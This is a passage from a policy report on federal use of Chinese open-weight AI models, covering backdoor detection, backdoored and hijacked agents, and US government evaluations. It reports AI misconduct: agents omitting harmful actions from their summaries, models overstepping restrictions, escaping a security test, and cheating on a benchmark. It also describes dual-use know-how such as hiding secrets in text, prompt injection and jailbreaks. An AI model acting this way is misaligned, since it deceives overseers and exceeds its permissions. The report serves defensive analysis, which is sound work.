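Because guessing triggers works so badly, researchers have looked for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. The biggest effort was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and government evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen, some of which had backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches.

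Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the tester has known clean and poisoned models to compare. Signs of tampering are harder to detect in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to an input that would set off bad behaviour. It takes far more computing, but it was arguably the more successful method as the models got bigger.

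In a 2024 round on language models, the four best teams' backdoor detectors had perfect scores, but the evaluators had only included backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. When they later tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied a lot, and the worst were close to random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models a similar change had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. The result is still a concern because an attacker who can try a trigger many times, or on many users, doesn't need it to work every time.

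TrojAI also found that clean models can develop something like a backdoor by accident. An image classifier that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut just as if someone had planted it. These "natural trojans" caused false alarms, and they mean that finding a trigger doesn't prove anyone put it there.

Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, since defenders can weaken a backdoor but can't be sure that it is gone. Hughes and colleagues tried cutting out parts of their backdoored models. Removing half of certain components made one type of backdoor work less than half as often, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that changed the tone of answers worked more often after cuts that reduced the models to guessing on the knowledge test.

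TrojAI left models with more than seven billion parameters largely unexamined, including nearly every model an agency would choose for demanding work. Newer scanners have gone somewhat further. The one that Microsoft announced in February 2026 relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then searches those fragments for strings that have unusual effects, such as drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt or making its output abruptly predictable. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance, but does need the weights, so the scanner can't check a model that is available only through an API.

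Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models whose backdoors produced insecure code, a harder task and closer to what an agency should worry about. The models had up to 14 billion parameters. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to measure the false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing that test. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

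The memorisation that this method depends on may not always be present. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for it in one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak evidence of it. They instead train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts, then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for where they differ, since the trusted model will have learned the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden part. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect, their method got between about 0.4 and 0.9 on eight backdoored models, against 0.2 to 0.3 for random ordering. It also picked out politically sensitive topics in an ordinary Qwen model. One weakness is that the researchers had added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain some.

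Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect model. But the models were tiny by current standards, with around 360 million parameters, and an attacker who knew about the method could make it less effective.

*ToxScreen* is the most discouraging of the recent tests, partly because it is the largest. Hughes and colleagues made about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their best search method ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, but only after they had put it on a list of about 24,000 candidates and tried each one in the right position in the prompt. On one model, 97 percent of the random candidates also produced the bad behaviour, so ranking the trigger first was not meaningful. Three methods that tried to construct the trigger from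 scratch never found it and instead kept producing jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

An agency could learn something useful by scanning a downloaded model, especially if the model is small and any backdoor is crude. It couldn't certify any model the size of DeepSeek-R1 as free of hidden behaviour, including an American one.

### Precaution without a known case

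Nobody has publicly shown that a government or a developer deliberately planted a backdoor in a Chinese or Russian model. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) cites the journalist Viola Zhou's report in Rest of World that no security backdoor had ever been publicly documented in a major Chinese model. Pliny's tampering with R1 does not count, because Pliny was an outsider. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security company HiddenLayer examined R1 and found no backdoors aimed at particular countries. The only real foreign models tested in the studies described here were Chinese, so the lack of findings about Russian models is very little evidence that they have no backdoors.

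Supporters of restrictions reply that this silence isn't reassuring because the detectors are too weak. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, stresses that the developers of Chinese models remain subject to the National Intelligence Law even when the models are free to download. By Fedasiuk's figures, Chinese models grew from 1 percent of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later, which would make a backdoor in one of them much more valuable. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, alleges no actual backdoor but adds that published weights don't reveal what text the developer trained on, what it filtered out or whether it embedded some rare behaviour. The precautionary argument, then, is that a developer might be unable to refuse its government, and that an agency couldn't detect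 the result but can buy a different model.

The main counterargument is that publishing a model with a backdoor would be reckless for a company like Alibaba, because one confirmed case could drive away customers all over the world. The evidence would also be permanent. On a hosted service, a developer could briefly change the answers for one user and leave no trace. A backdoor in published weights is in every copy, so the developer can't recall it, and researchers can examine it years later with better tools. Banerjee and Aarne also expect that a state caught using a backdoor would face diplomatic damage and possible retaliation.

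This is a serious argument, but it holds only if the company would be blamed when a backdoor was discovered. The company could say that a stranger had poisoned its training data, as Pliny did to DeepSeek, or that the flaw was an accident, as the one in R1 probably was. Outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. And an intelligence agency preparing for a war over Taiwan might care more about using a backdoor once than about protecting Alibaba's sales.

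Inspecting a model is more useful than critics claim, but it can't guarantee that the model has no hidden behaviour. Casper and colleagues point out that R1's release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. CrowdStrike's researchers, for example, found a flaw that DeepSeek hadn't disclosed, and they could read the model's reasoning as they worked. Researchers have far less access to the leading American models, whose weights are private. But people looking for one kind of problem can easily miss another, and most of the inspection so far has concerned censorship and careless code.

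Precaution also doesn't necessarily require a ban. According to Shopifreaks, Fedasiuk told Rest of World that developers could deal with the risk without a ban by training the censorship out of Chinese models and labelling products built on them. Retraining works for censorship because testers know which questions to ask the model afterwards. It would work less well for a backdoor, because nobody would know what to train out or how to check that it had gone.

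The precautionary case is strongest where a hidden flaw would do serious damage and a person is unlikely to catch it, as with code for login systems or analysis used in military planning. An agency gives up little by using another model for this work. The case is much weaker for a task like sorting public comments on a farm rule, where a backdoor would gain a foreign government almost nothing and staff can check a sample of the results. An agency that reviews and scans all AI-written code will catch some planted flaws along with the accidental ones, whichever country the model came from.

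## Added risk when a model acts as an agent

A chat model's bad answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. If the model gives the programmer at the Department of Agriculture a login page that lacks a security check, the programmer still has to copy the code, test it and put it online. An agent can do all of this itself, perhaps before anyone has looked at the page.

The model inside an agent only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, gives the model a list of tools and checks its output for requests in a fixed format, such as a command to open a file. The harness runs the requests it accepts, using whatever passwords and access rights it has, and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. This loop can go on for hours without a person involved. But the harness can also refuse a request, so, as *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out,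 getting a backdoored model to produce a well-formed request doesn't prove that an attacker could have carried out the action.

The damage therefore depends mostly on the agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". The directorate wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other American and allied cyber agencies, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

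Satoshi Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, lists five conditions that must all hold for a backdoored agent to leak a secret in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, published in August 2026. The agent must be able to reach the secret, the trigger must appear, the harness must let the agent act, some route to the outside must be open, and the attacker must be able to receive what comes out. An agency can stop the leak by preventing any one of these.

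### A coding agent with narrow or broad permissions

Suppose the department gives its programmer a coding agent that can change files in a code repository and connect to a network. The agent's model has a backdoor, and the programmer's work happens to trigger it.

Under narrow permissions, the agent works on a copy of one repository in an isolated workspace that the department wipes after each task. The agent has no passwords and can connect only to an internal server of approved software packages. A second person must approve its changes before they go live. Under broad permissions, the agent runs under the programmer's own account, with an open internet connection, and can publish changes itself.

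| Harmful action | Narrow permissions | Broad permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Write a login page with a hidden flaw | Possible, but a reviewer may catch it | Possible, and the page can go live without review |
| Read other projects' code | Not possible | Possible for everything the programmer can open |
| Steal passwords and keys | None in the workspace to steal | Possible for any that the account can reach |
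| Send files to an outside server | Blocked, unless the internal server passes them on | Possible |
| Delete files | Only the temporary copy | Shared repositories, and backups if the account can change them |
| Email colleagues in the programmer's name | Not possible | Possible if the account includes email |

Narrow permissions do little about the flawed login page, because writing code is the agent's job. They reduce the danger to roughly what it was with a chat model, where much depended on the person checking the code. According to *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoored open-weight agents, users may review each action at first, but as the agent keeps getting things right, they may switch to automatic approval and read only its summary. The compromised agent in the study left the harmful action out of its summary, so a reviewer at the department would need to read the changed code.

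A model could also leak a little information in text that the agency publishes or sends out. In one experiment that Matsuoka reviews, models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking writing, and the receiver recovered them 87 percent of the time. Thirty-two bits is only four characters of plain text, so this is a poor way to steal a document, but several messages could together carry a password.

If an agent has broad permissions, a stolen password may matter more than a stolen file because the attacker can then log in without the agent. Deleting the model would not end the intrusion. The department would also have to replace every password and key the agent could have read, and check whether it had changed any settings or backups.

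### Backdoors, hijacking and ordinary misbehaviour

If the department's logs show the agent sending a file to an unknown address, they may not show why. One possible explanation is a backdoor. The developer's intentions matter only for backdoors, so the fear of Chinese intelligence giving a company orders applies directly only to them.

An outsider can also hijack an agent whose model was not designed to do harm. In agent hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights. American products are vulnerable too. Matsuoka's examples include EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let a malicious email extract a user's private data. Microsoft fixed it, and no one is known to have used it against a customer. In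 August 2025, malware on programmers' computers tried to use the American coding agents installed there, including Claude and Gemini, to find sensitive files.

Models differ a lot in how well they resist hijacking, and CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than leading American ones. This could be a good reason to avoid DeepSeek, but the objection is to the quality of its models and would apply equally to a model from a careless American developer.

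An agent can also misbehave without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates because they require a restart.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude, an American model, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, told the agencies involved and briefed the White House. The incidents show that an agent can overstep its instructions on government websites without a foreign developer or a hostile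 outsider. They don't show how often an agent used by a federal agency would do the same, because they came from Anthropic's own tests and internal work.

### Experiments on compromised open-weight agents

Several research teams in 2026 built compromised agents to test how well the hidden behaviour worked and whether anyone could find it. In the Microsoft study *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed a very small part of a finished model's weights. In an Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters, the harmful action appeared in at least 98.8 percent of the test runs that contained the trigger and in none of the ordinary runs. The approach also worked on models from Google and Alibaba. An altered Alibaba model scored close to the original on standard benchmarks, so an agency that tested only how well the model worked would probably have missed the change.

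Strangers and insiders could alter an American model in the same way, so buying American gives limited protection. Zeng and colleagues also produced a detector, which caught 91.4 percent of the altered models but wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of the clean ones. If altered models are rare, most of the models it flags will be clean. For example, if an agency scans 1,000 models and one has a backdoor, the detector will probably catch it but will also flag about 97 clean models. The detector is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but a developer that planted a backdoor in some other way might not leave the same traces.

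In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoored coding agents, the malicious requests were not tied to one harness. An agency therefore couldn't count on avoiding a backdoor by running the model in different agent software.

Back-Reveal, one experiment that Matsuoka reviews, closely resembled the espionage case. Its researchers trained models from Alibaba, OpenAI and the French company Mistral to leak information saved from earlier conversations when triggered, and the triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time. The agents needed access to both the saved conversations and an outside server. The researchers used invented user profiles and simulated tools, so no real data leaked.

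Matsuoka's paper examines whether pieces like these could combine into something much worse. In the scenario, which Matsuoka names "Order 66" after a plot in *Star Wars*, many organisations run agents that carry the same dormant instruction. When a signal arrives, perhaps in an ordinary email, the agents delete every file and backup they can reach. Researchers have demonstrated each of the main steps separately in a laboratory, but that doesn't establish how likely the steps are to succeed together. Matsuoka reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the whole sequence and no forensic confirmation of a backdoor trained into the weights of a released model.

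Matsuoka assumes that a model's national origin is neither evidence of a backdoor nor a category of technical risk, and didn't compare models from different countries to test this. Matsuoka also accepts that the original developer is unusually well placed to plant a backdoor. Someone who believes that Beijing can give Alibaba orders could therefore accept all of the paper's technical analysis and still want to keep Alibaba's models out of AI agents used by federal agencies.

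### Whether agents make a ban more urgent

An undetected backdoor can do more damage when the model acts as an agent, because there may be no person checking the model's output before it causes harm. If many agencies use the same model, one trigger could affect all of them at once. Staff can remove a malicious instruction saved in an agent's memory by clearing the memory, but a backdoor in the weights stays in every copy of the model and can use the permissions of any harness that someone later connects to it.

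Agents in American products can also run on Chinese models without users noticing. Anysphere reportedly built Composer 2, a model in its Cursor coding tool, on an open-weight model from Moonshot, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). A federal contractor using Cursor could have given a model of Chinese origin access to its code while dealing only with an American company. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that replacing models built on Chinese ones can take months, which is a reason to act before agencies depend on them.

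The main counterargument is that isolation, narrow permissions and logging reduce the risk from any agent, and that agencies need them anyway because of hijacking and ordinary misbehaviour. Some good evidence supports isolation. In an experiment described by Matsuoka, researchers attacked agents running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, with malicious content designed to spread from one agent to the next. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials. Adding warnings to the agents' instructions helped only moderately. The most specific warning lowered the success rate from 65 to 37 percent. Running the agents in temporary isolated workspaces stopped the full attack in every configuration tested. An agency should therefore enforce limits outside the model instead of relying on instructions that the model may not follow.

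Isolation matters even when each group of agents looks fairly safe alone. Matsuoka gives an example with invented numbers, in which some agents are networked and others are more isolated. Before staff remove it, each compromised networked agent infects an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent infects an average of 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones. An outbreak confined to either group would die out, because each compromised agent infects fewer than one other agent of its own kind on average. But the two groups keep reinfecting each other, so the outbreak eventually grows by about 9 percent per round. In Matsuoka's second set of numbers, which assumes stricter isolation and faster removal, the outbreak shrinks by about 62 percent per round.

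Defenders of a ban can reply that agencies won't apply these measures consistently. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that former officials and security experts were concerned that old systems, contractors and agencies' own adoption of AI could open government networks to an accidental breach. The article followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The OpenClaw researchers examined 82 public configurations and found that none had the software's isolation setting turned on. Those users were not federal agencies, but the result suggests that people often leave optional protections off.

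Pressure to give agents more access is also likely to last, because much of their usefulness depends on it. For example, an agent needs access to a live system to repair it overnight. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, yet they also note that agents increasingly support critical work in defence and infrastructure. Logging will not fully offset the added risk. Agents produce enormous, repetitive logs, can act faster than people can monitor them, and may leave records that look legitimate because the actions came from a trusted account.

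These are good reasons not to rely on permissions alone, but they support a ban less than they seem to. An agency with poor controls is also exposed when it uses an American agent, and the breach DiMolfetta's sources feared was accidental. A ban reduces the chance of one kind of backdoor, while narrow permissions limit the damage from backdoors, hijacking and mistakes. But a ban is simpler to apply, because an agency can write it into a contract once, whereas it has to get permissions right for every agent and keep them right.

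An agency could also restrict foreign-origin models according to what the agent can do. It could bar them from any agent that holds passwords, reaches the open internet or changes live systems, but allow them in isolated workspaces. The two House chairmen took a similar approach to private companies in July, when they called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Federal agencies would find such a rule hard to enforce, because an employee can widen an agent's permissions in a few minutes, and a model that was allowed before the change would then break the rule.

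## What US government tests of Chinese models found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done most of the US government's public testing of Chinese AI, and found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than American ones. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and has no power to ban anything. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in June 2025 out of the former AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's current duties under a third name, but the center published its evaluations of Chinese models as CAISI.

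In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also directed CAISI to assess security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors and other malicious behaviour. CAISI has since published results on capability, cost, safeguards and political slant, but has not reported finding a backdoor. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration evaluate models for USAi, a shared AI platform for agencies, so a poor result could keep a model off the platform without a ban.

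### DeepSeek's models in September 2025

CAISI's first and broadest evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others built privately by CAISI with universities and other agencies. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's API. The results therefore apply to an agency running its own copy, and don't show what filters DeepSeek may have had on its servers.

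DeepSeek did worse than American models on every main measure, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every capability benchmark and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. An American model also cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek for similar performance, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini.

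The security results were worse. Hijacking attacks succeeded on average 12 times more often against agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, than against those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

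CAISI has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models since then, most of them much narrower.

| Published | Model | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political slant | Worse than American models on all five |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, political slant | Best Chinese model at its release; heavily censored in Chinese |
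| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About eight months behind the best American models, but often cheaper than a comparable one |
| July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | Probably the best open-weight model at its release; much harder to hijack |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 (with the UK AI Security Institute) | Hacking ability | Well behind the best American models |
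| September 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | Hacking ability | The most capable open-weight model at hacking so far |

### Hijacking and jailbreaks

The 12-fold difference in hijacking no longer describes the best Chinese models. For NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI planted malicious instructions in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office. (Z.ai is Zhipu's international name.) For each model and situation, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks and tried it on new cases. None of these attempts hijacked GLM-5.2.

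A developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used an automated system to invent attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the closed American ones. Tailored attacks are closer to what a foreign intelligence service would use, but CAISI tested them with only one malicious task and one delivery method. The result still shows that Chinese developers can fix this weakness, and that an agency can't assume DeepSeek's 2025 scores apply to Zhipu's models.

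How much a 12-fold difference matters depends on the underlying rates. Suppose a malicious email hijacks an American agent 1 percent of the time and a DeepSeek agent 12 percent of the time. If each email has an independent chance of success, then after ten of them the American agent has about a 10 percent chance of having been hijacked at least once, and the DeepSeek agent about 72 percent. An agency might accept a 10 percent risk for an agent with narrow permissions, but it would have difficulty justifying a 72 percent risk for any agent that reads mail from outside.

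In a jailbreak test, the attacker is the user. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 in early 2025, and it blocked none of them, according to Fortune (2025). GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

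Failing either kind of test is evidence of weak safeguards, not sabotage. If anyone can talk a model into writing malware, the more likely explanation is that its developer put less effort into safety, not that it secretly built the model to serve the Chinese government. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately. Zhipu published no results on hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2.

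Jailbreaks also matter less to most agencies than hijacking does. The programmer at the Department of Agriculture has little reason to ask for malware, and an outsider who wants it can download the weights and remove the refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Jailbreak resistance matters most for a chatbot that an agency offers to the public, because a stranger could make it produce something dangerous or embarrassing under the agency's name.

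### Agreement with the Communist Party

Chinese developers censor their models because Chinese rules require it. CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics in the 2025 evaluation, according to iHLS, an Israeli news site on security technology. CAISI used a larger set for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, so the two evaluations' scores aren't comparable.

The later score is the share of the Party's talking points that a model's answer agrees with, averaged across questions. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 percent in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, and 7 percent in English. It was barely censored in Spanish or Arabic. One answer can agree with some talking points and reject others, so a score of 26 percent doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers were propaganda.

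Outside researchers have found similar results. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news. The researchers asked both models each question in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, then had another AI model and human annotators assess the 7,200 answers. The answers differed significantly between the two models and between languages.

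This censorship hardly matters for most federal work. A model that gives the official Chinese account of Tiananmen Square can still convert a payroll program from one programming language to another. The censorship matters a lot for a State Department briefing on Taiwan or an intelligence summary of Chinese news. An analyst using the model in Chinese would also be working in the language where CAISI found the most censorship.

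The slant also affects work that has nothing to do with China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, reports how Chinese models answered questions about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to the Party's messaging in about one in three answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Some answers didn't mention the country in the question at all. An official who asked about minorities in an African country might get a defence of Chinese policy, which is easy to notice. CrowdStrike's finding that political words made R1's code less secure is more worrying, because a programmer could easily miss the weaknesses.

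A model can also be biased in ways that have little to do with Party slogans. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in *Hawkish AI?* that DeepSeek-V3 tended to recommend escalation when asked to choose responses to foreign policy crises. That would be a serious fault in a military planning tool, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended it, and V3 is now an old model.

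Fedasiuk's proposal to train the censorship out of Chinese models may be harder than it sounds. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the political guidance. An agency therefore shouldn't take a vendor's word that a "decensored" version is neutral.

### Capability and cost

CAISI's capability results can help an agency estimate what it would lose by giving up a Chinese model, but they provide little evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

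To combine many benchmarks into one score, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability $\theta_i$ and each task as a question with difficulty $\delta_j$, and finds the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. The chance that a model solves a task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}},$$

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts ability into points, with 400 points meaning ten times the odds of success. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, this gap implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

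CAISI also expresses the gap in months. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an OpenAI model from December 2025, so it was about six months behind. This is only weak evidence that the gap is narrowing, because it covers two models and CAISI used slightly different benchmarks for each.

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for, such as PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a software tool in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The two models scored almost the same on a mathematics contest, but PortBench is a more useful comparison for agencies because they have a lot of old software to rewrite.

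The 2025 result on cost has reversed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI calculated these costs from the developers' API prices, but DeepSeek's API is the way of using the model that agencies have most reason to avoid. An agency running its own copy would pay for computers and staff instead, which could be cheaper or more expensive depending on how heavily it used the model.

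### Hacking ability

Since July 2026 CAISI has focused on how well Chinese models can attack computers. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two institutes gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into exploits that let an attacker run any program, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

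Kimi K3 did better against a simulated company network. A complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run agency.

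GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, was a much bigger step. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The paper also reported Anthropic's own tests, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, so this comparison deserves some caution.

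Researchers with less at stake also support the basic finding. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Irregular, an AI security company, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model still trailed the leading models and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

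These results matter for national security, but they provide little support for barring agencies from using the models. A criminal can download GLM-5.3 whether or not the Treasury uses it. The House Homeland Security Committee points to breaches at several South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Restricting what US federal employees may install would not have prevented those breaches.

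Hacking ability matters for agency use because an agent that is good at breaking into systems can do more harm if someone hijacks it or if it exceeds its instructions. GLM-5.3's tendency to ignore instructions makes such harm more likely. But the best American models are even better at hacking, so an agency should worry about the combination of hacking ability and poor control in any model it gives passwords to.

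### Objections to the tests

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, calls the 2025 evaluation a political "hit piece" and argues that it contains no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. He is right about the lack of evidence, but CAISI's main findings were about poor safeguards, censorship and performance, none of which depends on a backdoor. The political complaint fits Lutnick's statement better than it fits the tests. Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", although CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models.

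CAISI has a policy mandate, and its parent department wants American companies to win. Someone who suspects bias could reasonably discount its results from private benchmarks, which outsiders can't repeat. But CAISI later reported that V4 Pro was often cheaper than its American rival and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, neither of which helps the case against Chinese models. It also chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. The UK AISI, which has no stake in American procurement, agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking and was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks.

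A better objection concerns the American models CAISI chose for comparison. Of the four in the 2025 evaluation, an agency that wants to run a model on its own machines could download only gpt-oss, not GPT-5 or Opus 4. By the scores CAISI published that December, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight capability benchmarks, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven. The House Homeland Security Committee, which wants Chinese models out of federal contract work, also concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative. In the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI didn't name the American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on exploits, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for these unnamed rivals.

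CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards and resistance to hijacking under unequal conditions, running the American models with the extra filters their developers normally use and the Chinese models without any. CAISI's reason was that an organisation hosting the Chinese weights would get no such filters by default. That accurately describes what an agency would download, but the agency could add its own filters, and CAISI didn't measure how much they would help.

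In the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' filters so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. Each choice makes sense for its own test, but together they give the American models their best possible scores for both ability and safety, a combination no ordinary customer can buy in one product. An agency using the public version of an American model might find it somewhat less capable at security work than the version CAISI tested.

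CAISI also found cheating when it reviewed transcripts from a hacking benchmark called Cybench. GPT-5 had looked up a solution online in three cases, and OpenAI's o3 had done so in one. NIST reported no such cases for DeepSeek's R1 models or Alibaba's QwQ. Three cases are far too few to explain GPT-5's lead of more than 30 points over DeepSeek on that benchmark.

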